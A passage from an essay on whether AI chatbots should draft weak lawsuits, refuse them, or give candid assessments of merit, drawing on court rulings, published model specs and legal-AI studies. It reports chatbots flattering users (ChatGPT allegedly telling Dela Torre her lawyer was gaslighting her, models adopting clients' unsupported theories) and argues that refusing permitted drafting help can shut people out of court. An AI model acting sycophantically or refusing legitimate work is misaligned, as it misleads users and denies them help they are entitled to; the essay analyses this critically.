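Refused users can also go elsewhere. A lawyer who knew Dela Torre's case had, in a sense, already refused her and explained why, and she responded by turning to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had refused too, she could have tried another chatbot within minutes, perhaps one more likely to invent citations. Nippon alleges that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. That may be true if she would otherwise have written everything herself, but it is much less likely if she would have used a competing product. Refusal by a single provider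 would probably move many weak filings to other tools, though nobody knows how many. If every provider refused, filings would fall further, but users refused by mistake would find it harder to get help elsewhere.

### The case for drafting everything

Nippon had lawyers to write its motions, but Dela Torre had fired hers. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Pierga that when he worked for a judge, he saw people without lawyers struggle to put arguments in the form courts require and to understand the rules of evidence or the schedule for filing briefs. AI can help with all of these. Litigants have long used books of legal forms for the same purpose, and Perlin thinks that AI, on balance, gives people access to courts that they would not otherwise have. But he worries that AI output can look convincing and still be wrong.

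Another argument for full drafting is that the person with the grievance should decide whether to sue. Nobody expects a word processor to check whether a claim has merit before printing it. Litigants are responsible for what they file, as the Seventh Circuit stressed in the case above, and courts exist to separate good claims from bad ones. The court did that quickly in Dela Torre's first case, rejecting her motion about three weeks after she filed it.

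Those three weeks were still expensive, however. Her motion was entry 37 on the court's docket, and the order denying it was entry 94. Many entries in between were presumably her own filings, which Nippon's lawyers had to read and sometimes answer. The ruling also did not stop her from adding Nippon to the second suit.

Another problem with the argument from equality is that people with lawyers don't get full drafting. A lawyer who signs a federal court paper vouches under Rule 11 that its legal arguments are at least not frivolous, and a competent one tells the client the odds before starting. Vu pointed out that plaintiffs' lawyers have traditionally picked cases they can win and motions that will work. A person who receives a polished motion without comment gets only the drafting. If the aim is to give people without lawyers what other people have, the chatbot should also offer the judgement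 a lawyer would.

Respect for a user's autonomy is also a better reason to draft a weak motion than to stay silent about its weakness. Telling Dela Torre that her motion would probably fail would have left her free to file it. Repeating such an assessment at every request would be nagging if the user has already heard it and wants to get on with the work. A lawyer using the same chatbot to draft a long-shot motion may not need the assessment.

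### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. This version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

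The passage most relevant to weak claims is OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model can raise consequences that the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". For a weak lawsuit, this seems to mean giving a candid assessment and then respecting the user's decision, rather than refusing or drafting everything.

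In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new Spec with the previous one, OpenAI counts both going straight to the order and flatly refusing as violations. The model should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception. OpenAI also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

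The cake is an easy case, though, because the user had asked for restraint beforehand and nobody else is affected. Dela Torre had not asked ChatGPT to restrain her, and Nippon had to pay for what she filed. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to make difficult choices.

OpenAI's rule on objectivity is more useful here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it should not take a side merely because it thinks they want to hear it. Dela Torre allegedly asked for two things, and the rule treats them differently. It allows a one-sided draft of a motion, because a motion is advocacy. But whether her lawyer was misleading her was a factual question, and taking her side just to please her would break the rule.

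The Spec gives opponents less protection. Under the value of care, OpenAI wants its models to consider the people their work affects and to follow professional norms, which for a court filing would presumably include checking that the cited cases exist. A model also needs explicit permission before causing side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. But users can change this default, and a determined litigant would give permission. The cost of answering a lawsuit is also arguably a direct result of suing rather than a side effect.

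In the 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to follow instructions except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion". Safe completion is a training method OpenAI introduced that year. Its earlier training had encouraged models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. The new method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety rules, so a model can give general information and leave out a dangerous detail. OpenAI developed it for subjects such as biology and computer security, where a few details can make an answer dangerous. A model can also judge its answer instead of the request when it helps with a lawsuit, but the danger there is seldom in a detail it can omit, since a motion may have nothing left without its weak argument.

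Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule for legal questions from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which said that models should provide information without giving "regulated advice". Companies building on OpenAI's models could change this default.

In a new constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give people honest assessments even when they will not like them, and to disagree with experts when there is good reason. Claude could therefore contradict a lawyer's letter, but the user's frustration would not be a good enough reason. Claude should tell people when it declines a task so that they can look for help elsewhere, though it need not always explain why. It also should not deliberately do weaker work while pretending to do its best. A chatbot following these rules could decline to write a motion it thought was hopeless, or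 write it with a warning, but could not deliberately write a bad one without saying so.

Models don't always follow these documents, and OpenAI admits that its own do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 followed its developer's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on the rule about regulated advice. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals. Those models are now old, but these results suggest they were more likely to give too much legal help than to refuse to help.

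## What it means to leave merit to the court

A provider that refuses to help with weak claims first has to decide which claims are weak, and arguably that is a court's job. The full argument has four steps:

1. Only a court may decide, with binding effect, whether a claim has merit.
2. Anyone who withholds the means of filing a claim because it looks weak is deciding its merit in practice.
3. Nobody except a court should decide merit in practice.
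4. So an AI provider should not withhold drafting help because a claim looks weak.

The third step is easy to leave unstated, and it is the shakiest.

European and American courts have ruled on versions of these steps in cases about prisons, legal aid offices and a labour agency. None of the rulings binds an AI company, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds the states that signed it and the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government. Neither stops a private firm from declining to draft a lawsuit. The reasoning is still useful because the judges had to work out what is wrong with letting someone other than a court judge a claim.

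### A minister and a prisoner's claim

After a riot at Parkhurst Prison in England in October 1969, an injured officer said he thought Sidney Golder was one of the prisoners who had attacked him. Another officer reported that Golder had been with him in the television room. The prison never charged Golder, but he suspected that the accusation had kept him from getting parole, and he wanted to sue the first officer for libel. Under the prison rules he needed the Home Secretary's permission even to consult a solicitor, and the Home Secretary refused.

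The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975) held that this refusal breached Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing in civil disputes. Article 6 does not mention a right to start a case, but the judges inferred one because fair procedure is useless to someone the government can keep out of court. They added that only an independent court could rule on Golder's claim, and that it was not for the Home Secretary to assess its chances. Within six months, Roy Jenkins, by then Home Secretary, told Parliament that prisoners would no longer have to petition before seeking legal advice about a civil claim, according to the official record of debates (Hansard, 1975).

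*Golder* supports the first step, but that step still allows others to give an opinion on a claim's merit. A court's decision is special because it binds the parties. The solicitor Golder wanted to see could have told him his claim was hopeless, and nobody would have accused the solicitor of taking over the court's job. A chatbot that gives a frank opinion is in the same position.

The Home Secretary was also a poor judge of this claim, because the officer worked for him. An AI company rarely has a stake in a user's dispute, but it does when the user wants to sue the company. Refusing that claim as weak would closely resemble what happened to Golder. Fear of liability could also bias an AI company. If insurers like Nippon can recover their costs from AI companies, those companies will have a financial reason to treat doubtful claims as hopeless.

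### When withholding help closes the court

The British government pointed out that Golder could sue once he left prison. An English court would probably have heard his claim even earlier if he had managed to file it. The European Court of Human Rights replied that a practical hindrance, even a temporary one, can breach the Convention just as a legal ban can. The UK Supreme Court later took a similar view when it struck down high employment tribunal fees in the *UNISON* case (2017).

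This comes close to the second step of the argument. But Golder could not get around the refusal, because the prison would have stopped any letter he wrote to a solicitor.

In a similar case, Belgium held Michel Aerts in a prison's psychiatric wing for seven months while he waited for a place at a suitable institution. He wanted to take his case about the detention to the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, but Belgian law required him to have a lawyer there and he could not afford one. The legal aid board turned him down because his appeal did not appear well-founded. In *Aerts v. Belgium* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the board should have left the appeal's prospects to the Court of Cassation, and that its refusal had damaged "the very essence" of his right to a tribunal.

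A refusal matters less when the person can go ahead without the help. In *Gnahoré v. France* (2000), as summarised by the human rights site inimoigustegiid.ee, a man was also refused legal aid because his appeal looked weak. The judges found no breach because he could bring the appeal without a lawyer and could challenge the refusal.

American law makes a related distinction between failing to help someone and obstructing them. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), Arizona prisoners complained that poor law libraries and legal assistance were keeping them from the courts. The Supreme Court rejected a free-standing right to a law library. Prisoners must show an actual injury, meaning that the shortcomings hindered a non-frivolous claim, according to LexPlug's *Lewis v. Casey*. The law review article *Meaningful or Meaningless?* explains that appeals courts have since disagreed about whether prisoners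 have a right to help with legal materials once they have filed a complaint.

A chatbot that refuses to draft is failing to help, but most users can still write the complaint themselves, fill in a court form or open a competing product. The second step is therefore usually false for a single provider and an ordinary user. It becomes more plausible if every provider refuses the same claims, or if the user cannot write in English or has a disability that makes writing very hard. Time also matters, because a refusal on the last evening before a deadline could be as final as the Home Secretary's. Dela Torre had two days left when she filed her motion to reopen.

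### Screening that judges have accepted

Public bodies other than courts also screen claims for merit, and judges have allowed this under certain conditions. Marie-Françoise Del Sol wanted to challenge her divorce in France's Court of Cassation after an appeal court upheld it and reduced her maintenance. She was poor enough for legal aid, but the legal aid office found no arguable ground of appeal. Like Aerts, she could not bring the appeal without a lawyer.

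In *Case of Del Sol v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights this time found no violation, by five votes to two. It relied on three safeguards. The legal aid office was a mixed panel that included a judge, lawyers, civil servants and a member of the public. Del Sol could appeal against its decision to the president of the Court of Cassation, and did. Two courts had already heard her case. The French government argued that its test was milder than Belgium's because it removed only arguments that could not succeed, whereas the Belgian board had asked whether the appeal was well-founded.

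On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Essaadi c. France* (2002) reached the same result for a man the French office had refused three times.

The two dissenting judges in *Del Sol* objected that only the poorest litigants had to pass a merit check before they could reach the court. Chatbots that screened claims would create the same inequality, since people with money could still pay a lawyer to write the papers. The dissenters also found the government's case circular, because it faulted Del Sol for not setting out grounds of appeal that she needed a specialist lawyer to formulate. A chatbot could make the same mistake by judging a claim on the user's first rambling account. The useful fact may come out only during drafting, when the chatbot asks who said what and when.

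Belgium kept its merit check after losing the *Aerts* case, but changed the procedure. The Committee of Ministers' *Case of Aerts against Belgium* (2005) describes the new system. A lawyer first writes a reasoned opinion on the proposed appeal. The parties learn what it says and can attend a hearing, where they speak last. The office then announces its decision in public and gives reasons. The European judges accepted this arrangement in 2002.

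The third step is too strong, because someone other than a court can sometimes stop a claim if the test is lenient and the claimant has a real chance to answer. A chatbot's refusal normally comes with no hearing or appeal, though a provider could copy parts of the Belgian procedure by giving reasons and inviting the user to reply.

### How weak is weak enough?

The main American case on where to draw the line began in a Phoenix restaurant in 1978. The restaurant fired Myrland Helton, a senior waitress, who believed it did so because she had tried to organise a union. She and others picketed it and handed out leaflets accusing managers of unwanted sexual advances. A manager threatened to "get even". The restaurant then sued the picketers for libel and for interfering with its business, asking for $500,000 in punitive damages among other demands.

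The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects union activity, treated the suit as retaliation. After a four-day hearing, one of its administrative judges decided that the suit had no reasonable basis, and the Board ordered the restaurant to withdraw it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bill Johnson's Restaurants, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1983) unanimously set that order aside. The justices recognised that even a hopeless suit would probably force hourly-paid waitresses to hire lawyers. But the Board's judge had decided which witnesses to believe, which was the state court's job. The Board could halt a retaliatory suit only if the suit lacked a reasonable basis. It had to leave genuine disputes of fact, and any legal theory with a "realistic chance" of success, to the state court.

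The restaurant's suit shows how a screener can go wrong. While the Board's judge was still considering the case, the state court threw out the claims about interference with business but left the libel claim for trial. The Board's judge, who apparently never learned of that ruling, found the libel claim groundless along with the others.

In a hypothetical example from the opinion, a leaflet accuses a manager of making a sexual advance on a certain date, and he sues for libel. If he offers no evidence that the leaflet is false and cannot explain why he has none, the Board may stop his suit. If he testifies that he was somewhere else that day, the Board has to let the court decide whether he is lying. A chatbot is less able than the Board to settle such a question because it hears from only one of the two people. It can more easily spot a claim that the law plainly rules out, such as the argument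 that wages are not taxable income.

Ten years later the justices gave a stricter definition of a baseless suit. Columbia Pictures had sued a Palm Springs hotel for renting films on videodisc to guests, and the hotel replied that the suit was a sham meant to stifle competition. Columbia lost its copyright claim, but the suit was not a sham. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993), a suit is "objectively baseless" only if "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits." Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome but thought that a suit with some chance of success could still be unreasonable. A suit that costs $50,000 to recover $50 might be an example.

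Courts draw much the same line in prisoners' cases. A prisoner who says that officials deprived him of the chance to sue must show that the lost claim was "nonfrivolous" or "arguable", in the words of *Burton v. Foulk* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. American law therefore protects many claims that will probably lose. A provider following this approach could refuse frivolous claims but would help with claims that were merely weak.

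### Lawyers turn people away too

Private lawyers routinely decline weak cases, and few people think they are taking over the courts' role by doing so. It is hard to see why a chatbot should not be allowed to do the same.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, set out what lawyers owe to clients and courts. Rule 3.1 forbids lawyers from bringing frivolous claims but allows good-faith arguments for changing the law. According to the official comment, a claim is not frivolous just because the lawyer expects it to lose. Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to turn down or leave a case if taking part would break the law or the professional rules. It also lets them leave for other reasons, including a fundamental disagreement with the client. A lawyer who leaves must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice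 and handing over papers, and often needs the court's permission. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to give clients independent judgement and candid advice, which can cover money and morals as well as law.

The comparison gives a provider some room to refuse, but it also suggests duties of candour and care about timing that a simple refusal would not meet. Suppose a chatbot drafts a complaint and three weeks later decides that the claim is too weak, so it won't help the user respond to a motion to dismiss. A lawyer could not simply withdraw at that point. The user now has a live case and a deadline, and is worse off than if the chatbot had refused at the start.

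In other ways, a chatbot has less reason to refuse than a lawyer. A lawyer who signs a complaint vouches for it, whereas a self-represented person signs their own. Lawyers also turn down many good cases because they lack the time or the case would not pay. Several lawyers may turn down the homeowner with the unfinished bathroom even though they think she is right. A chatbot can draft her complaint for very little money, so a refusal on grounds of merit would reflect only its view of her claim. A chatbot has no licence to practise law, so the rules on unauthorized practice may limit how far it can act as her lawyer.

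Lawyers' first impressions can be wrong, as one of Ahmed Essaadi's earlier cases shows. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a Moroccan bank sent him a registered letter returning an unpaid cheque from his cousin for 220,000 dirhams. The French post office gave the letter to the cousin's daughter, who lived with another man called Ahmed Essaadi. The intended recipient sued the post office with legal aid, but his appointed lawyer doubted the claim. The head of the local bar, who was also representing the post office, refused to replace the lawyer. A French court later found nothing improper in this. The trial court dismissed the claim because Essaadi had complained too late.

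The claimant won on appeal but received only 3,000 francs. The small award makes the lawyer's doubts look reasonable. But if the lawyer had been able to stop the case, a claim with some merit would never have reached the judges who upheld it.

### A few providers and millions of users

If one lawyer turns a person away, they can ask another, who may see the claim differently. But a handful of AI companies serve very large numbers of people, and each applies roughly the same judgement to everyone it serves.

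Suppose each lawyer has a 30% chance of wrongly turning down a certain good claim, and lawyers decide independently. Someone who asks five of them has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being turned down by all five (0.3⁵). If five chatbots have the same 30% error rate but tend to make the same mistakes, asking all five hardly helps. If they always agree, the chance of five refusals is still 30%.

When one lawyer or chatbot turns down a claim, others are more likely to turn it down too, but not certain to. Lawyers face similar costs and fears, which may be why Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and organisations and found none to take his case. Chatbots from different companies sometimes disagree, and one model may change its answer when a user rephrases the question. But developers train their models on much of the same text, including the same published cases, so their mistakes are unlikely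 to be independent.

The worry also applies, less strongly, to opinions. If every popular chatbot says that a certain kind of discrimination claim almost never succeeds, fewer people will bring one, even though they remain free to, and some of those who don't would have won.

Uniformity has one advantage, however. A company that discovers its model is wrong about, say, a state's deadline for malpractice claims can correct the error for every user at once, which nobody can do across thousands of law offices. This advantage depends on the company discovering the error.

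### Claims that change the law

Courts can only develop the law in cases that someone brings. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *BE & K Construction Co. v. NLRB* (2002). A contractor modernising a California steel mill had sued several unions, claiming that they were trying to delay the work because the contractor's employees were not in a union. The contractor lost or withdrew every claim. The labour board then declared the suit illegal because it had failed and the contractor had brought it to retaliate.

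The justices overturned the board's decision. They pointed out that a person can have a genuine grievance and still lose. A loss shows only that the plaintiff did not prove their story, which may still be true. Reasonable suits that fail also bring disputed facts into the open and help courts develop legal theories "that may not gain acceptance the first time around". The justices did not limit courts' own power to penalise litigants.

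Even a court can be too quick to use that power. Earlier in the same dispute, a trial judge penalised the contractor under Rule 11 for repeating claims the court had already rejected. An appeals court reversed the penalty because the contractor had reasonably believed it needed to repeat them to keep its right to appeal. A chatbot could easily make the trial judge's mistake when a user repeats a rejected claim.

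Golder's case against the UK is an example of how law develops. Article 6 did not mention a right to go to court, and the government argued that there was none. When the Home Secretary turned Golder down in April 1970, a cautious adviser might well have told him that a complaint about the refusal was unlikely to succeed. In the United States, Clarence Gideon, a Florida prisoner, petitioned the Supreme Court without a lawyer in 1962, arguing that the state should have given him one for his criminal trial. The Court had largely rejected that argument 20 years before. An accurate assessment would have been that he would probably lose, but the justices ruled for him unanimously.

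But cases like these are rare. Most weak claims, such as those that fail because the plaintiff has no evidence, would not change the law. A badly argued test case can even do harm by giving a court an easy chance to confirm a precedent that a better-prepared plaintiff might have overturned.

The objection is therefore strongest for claims that are weak only because of precedent. Besides warning the user about the odds, a chatbot could help them state in the complaint that they are asking the court to change the law.

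### Three questions for any response

Whether a person can still reach the court after an AI system refuses to help depends on what else they can use and how much time they have. A refusal would barely inconvenience a retired teacher with two months left to file, but it could end the claim of someone who reads little English and has until midnight.

A response can be judged by whether it adds true information or takes away the user's ability to act. An honest opinion informs users and leaves them able to do everything they could do before, while a refusal takes away a tool they could have used. A warning that exaggerates the risk of a fine is harder to classify. It looks like information, but it can deter a person with a good claim as surely as a refusal would, and the person may never realise that it was wrong. A compulsory delay is also hard to classify because it takes away some ability,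 though perhaps only for an hour.

In England, a woman with anorexia applied for special legal aid funding to ask a court to let doctors treat her with psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. An official refused in February 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *EB v Director of Legal Aid Casework*, the official had wrongly assumed that she wanted to take the drug unsupervised, and had put the cost at about £180,000 when it was really around £40,000. A judge overturned the refusal in 2026. The errors could be found and corrected because the official's reasoning was on record and she could challenge it in court.

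A judge can throw out a weak claim that a chatbot drafted and the user filed, but no judge will see a good claim if the chatbot wrongly refuses to draft it and the user gives up. The chatbot's provider may never learn of that mistake.

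## Candid assessments of merit

A merit assessment tells people how likely their claim is to succeed and why, and lets them decide whether to file. Lawyers routinely give these assessments, but most people with a civil dispute never get one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. According to the survey, low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

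### The steps of an assessment

Take the homeowner whose contractor never remodelled her bathroom. A chatbot could assess her claim in the order a careful lawyer might use:

1. Check deadlines and other bars. The chatbot asks where she lives and when the contractor broke his promise, because time limits differ between states. It also asks whether the contract requires arbitration and whether she has already sued or settled.
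2. List the elements, meaning everything she has to prove. For breach of contract, these are roughly that the two had an agreement, that she kept her side of it, that he broke his, and that she lost money as a result.
3. Match the evidence to each element. A signed quote supports the agreement and a bank record supports the payment. If he promised a finishing date only by phone, it is her word against his.
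4. State the other side's best argument. The contractor may say that she kept changing the design or would not let him in.
5. Give a likelihood and say how uncertain it is. Her claim looks strong, but the chatbot has not heard from the contractor.
6. Say what would change the opinion. A text message in which she told him to stop work would weaken the claim considerably.

Deadlines come first because a single date can make the other steps unnecessary. The other side's argument is probably the easiest part to leave out, because users rarely ask for it.

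A chatbot will often lack information it needs. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends that tools for the public state their assumptions, ask for missing facts or the jurisdiction, and refuse only the specific claim they cannot support. A chatbot that is unsure of a state's time limit, for example, can say so and carry on with the rest of its answer. Such tools also have to do some checks that lawyers do for themselves, such as finding out whether a later court has overruled a case, because a homeowner may not know to do them.

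### A claim that fails on its dates

Branden Deysel resigned in writing from Electra Lift, an Australian company, in October 2022. About two and a half years later, he applied to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, claiming that the company had unlawfully dismissed him. The law allows 21 days for such an application. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), the Commission put the delay at 919 days and refused to extend the deadline.

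Deysel had used ChatGPT to prepare the application, and he included an extract from its advice. ChatGPT had told him the company had broken various employment and other laws, and had suggested several legal actions, including this one. The tribunal could see no basis for the advice, called the proceedings "hopeless", and rejected the application without needing to hear from the company.

To assess the claim candidly, a chatbot could have started by asking Deysel when his job ended. The tribunal can extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances, so the chatbot could then have asked why he waited. Deysel said he had not known his rights and had feared retaliation. The tribunal has repeatedly held that not knowing the deadline is no excuse, and he had no evidence of retaliation. The chatbot could have explained this in a few sentences.

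ChatGPT advised Deysel to consult a lawyer or a union representative, but he didn't. Nothing in the decision suggests that ChatGPT mentioned the 21-day limit. Advice to see a lawyer is easy to ignore when it comes with a list of lawsuits to file. A specific reason why the claim would fail might have been harder to ignore.

### A reply to Dela Torre

Graciela Dela Torre's request was harder. She wanted to reopen a lawsuit she had settled a year earlier, the rule had exceptions, and she had very little time left. A candid reply could have been fairly short:

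> I think this motion will probably fail. You signed a release, the court dismissed the case with prejudice, and judges reopen settled cases on only a few grounds. The closest grounds are new evidence and misconduct. New evidence has to be something you couldn't reasonably have found in time, and you could have asked for the full agreement before signing. The misconduct has to be the insurer's, but your complaint is about your own lawyers. The insurer will also argue that you took its money and waited almost a year. I'd put your chances below one in ten, based on the rule and your account rather than a count of similar cases, and I haven't seen the agreement. An email showing that the insurer lied about a term would make me more hopeful. Do you have anything like that? The deadline for both grounds is January 24, and if you still want to file, I'll draft the motion now. You may have a better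 claim against your former lawyers, but it has its own deadline, so I'd suggest asking a different lawyer about it soon.

The weakest part of this reply is the figure "below one in ten", which is a guess that she might have taken for a measurement. But without a figure, one person may read "probably fail" as a one-in-three chance of winning and another as one in fifty. A rough figure with an honest account of where it came from seems better than a precise figure or none.

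### Forecasts from court records

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well anyone can predict ordinary lawsuits. The researchers collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states, with 835,190 filings and orders. A language model extracted information from each document. A separate statistical model then estimated, at each point in a case, the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers trained the statistical model on the older 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

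The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. Forecasts that gave a win a probability above 90% were right 97% of the time, and equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. However, only about one document in twenty received a forecast this confident. Forecasts in the middle of the range were right about half the time.

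These figures do not measure how well a chatbot could assess a claim before anyone files it. The model had access to both sides' papers and any rulings the judge had already made, such as a decision on a motion to dismiss. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were its most useful information. A chatbot usually has one person's story and perhaps a few documents. The study also covered only disputes that reached a court, and many of those plaintiffs presumably had lawyers who had already turned away weaker claims.

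The outcome data are imperfect too, because Lera and colleagues counted a case as a loss if the parties settled and the court's records showed only a dismissal. Some plaintiffs who "lost" were paid. A person deciding whether to sue cares about that money, so an assessment should consider the chance of a settlement as well as the chance of winning.

Waiting for more filings may not make an opinion much firmer, which is one reason to assess a claim early. Among cases of the same length, forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated. Extra information about the facts, the judge and the law firms raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%, and it helped least in the hardest cases. An honest assessment of many claims is that they could go either way. Injury claims were the most predictable, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least.

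Language models can also make forecasts themselves. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court had found that a state violated someone's rights. Given one case with a violation and one without, Claude would assign the higher probability of a violation to the correct case about 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 85%. A simple program that only counted words managed 84%, but it had learned from 9,000 earlier cases, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the language models. All three had an advantage that a chatbot lacks, because they read facts that the judges had already sorted and written up. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also found Claude mildly overconfident.

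A correct forecast can come with poor reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to read GPT-5.4's reasoning about cases from the same court. They found its analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow", and they warn against treating accuracy as a measure of reasoning. The quality of the reasoning matters to someone deciding whether to sue, because they can check reasons, unlike a percentage, against their own documents.

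### Forecasts from a conversation

A chatbot has to get the facts from the user before it can assess a claim. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 461 cases from Chinese courts and US federal courts. Legal experts wrote up each case twice, once as the client believed it and once as the court found it. An AI model playing the lawyer could then question a simulated client for up to ten turns before writing a memo. A panel of other models scored the memo against the court's version.

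The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. That is roughly the share of the experts' points that its memos handled correctly, not the share of its predictions that came true. GPT-5.5 rarely made things up, scoring 0.934 for keeping its claims to what the conversation supported. It was weaker at asking the follow-up questions the experts wanted, scoring 0.576.

The simulated clients had different personalities, and models did much worse with clients who were deferential or said little than with clients who argued back. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because the deferential and reluctant clients need guidance most.

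Scores from AI judges deserve some suspicion. Raina and colleagues found that such judges agreed only weakly with human annotators about the quality of legal reasoning. The judges in DLawBench did much better, matching legal experts on 95.5% of 422 checklist items, probably because narrow questions such as "did the memo address the deadline?" are easier to judge. A bigger limitation is that the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

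Real users also write less tidily than the people who set legal exams. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that most legal tests overstate AI's ability because a lawyer has already put the facts in order and removed what is irrelevant. They added typing errors to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, as often as every second word, or surrounded the questions with up to 60 sentences describing scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and some models' rankings changed.

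That experiment is only suggestive, as Lou and Shin say. They used three small, old OpenAI models, and few people misspell every second word. But it may understate the problem, because a real account of a dispute is full of details that sound important but aren't, and these are harder to ignore than scenery. The account can also leave out the date that decides the case, which a chatbot can only get by asking.

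### Taking the client's side

Sycophancy can be hard to spot in legal work because it looks like good advocacy. In one DLawBench case, a client believed an employer had underpaid wages by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It had accepted the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or policy promised that pay.

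In another case, the client gave short, evasive answers about a news report and a photograph. The AI model Kimi-K2.6 assumed in the client's favour that the report was fabricated and that the person in the photo was identifiable, although the client had established neither.

Models can also flatter people without agreeing with any particular statement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) calls this "social sycophancy", which means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. ChatGPT allegedly answered that Dela Torre's lawyer was gaslighting her, which fits that description. The paper also found that sycophancy makes people trust and rely on an AI system more, so the users who most need a second opinion may become less likely to seek one.

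Models can also make the mistake of deferring to an official-looking document. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal texts in which they had quietly altered dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws. The models tended to trust the altered texts even though the instructions allowed them to disregard anything misleading, and larger models resisted less than smaller ones. The questions concerned EU law, and none of the models was among the strongest now available.

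The letter from Dela Torre's lawyer was mostly right but slightly overstated, so a chatbot could have made either mistake. It would have dismissed the letter if it relied only on her, and missed the exceptions if it relied only on the letter, so it needed to compare both with the rule.

Sycophantic advice may still be better than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

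When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people who used it still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but learn from the facts they are given. People shifted less if they used AI less often.

It is unclear how far this applies to lawsuits. Nobody in the experiment had been through a year-long, angry dispute with an insurer. The comparison was also with having no advice, whereas Dela Torre already had a lawyer's opinion and used ChatGPT to reject it.

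### What a fairly accurate chatbot gets wrong

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their claims, 150 of the claims are good, and the chatbot judges 90% of each kind correctly. It would call 15 of the good claims weak and 85 of the weak claims good.

In this invented example, the chatbot's two verdicts would not be equally reliable. It would call 780 claims weak and be right about 765 of them, or 98%. It would call 220 claims sound and be right about only 135, or 61%. When most claims are weak, even a small error rate among them means that many of the claims the chatbot calls sound are actually weak. A user would therefore have more reason to doubt an encouraging verdict than a discouraging one. If half the claims were sound, both verdicts would be right 90% of the time.

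The chatbot could also abstain by saying that it cannot tell whether a claim is good or weak. Suppose it abstains on 300 of the claims, 45 good and 255 weak, including 80 of the 100 it would otherwise have misjudged.

| | Gives a verdict on every claim | Abstains on 300 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Good claims called weak | 15 | 3 |
| Weak claims called sound | 85 | 17 |
| "Weak" verdicts that are right | 98% | 99.5% |
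| "Sound" verdicts that are right | 61% | 86% |
| People who get no verdict | 0 | 300 |

The drawback is that 220 of those 300 people would otherwise have received a correct verdict. They can still get the rest of the assessment, including the deadline, the elements of the claim and a list of missing evidence. For the 12 people whose good claims the chatbot would have called weak, "I can't tell, and this is what I would need to know" is a much better answer.

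All of this depends on whether the chatbot can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it abstained at random, it would avoid about 30 mistakes instead of 80, and its remaining verdicts would be no more reliable than before.

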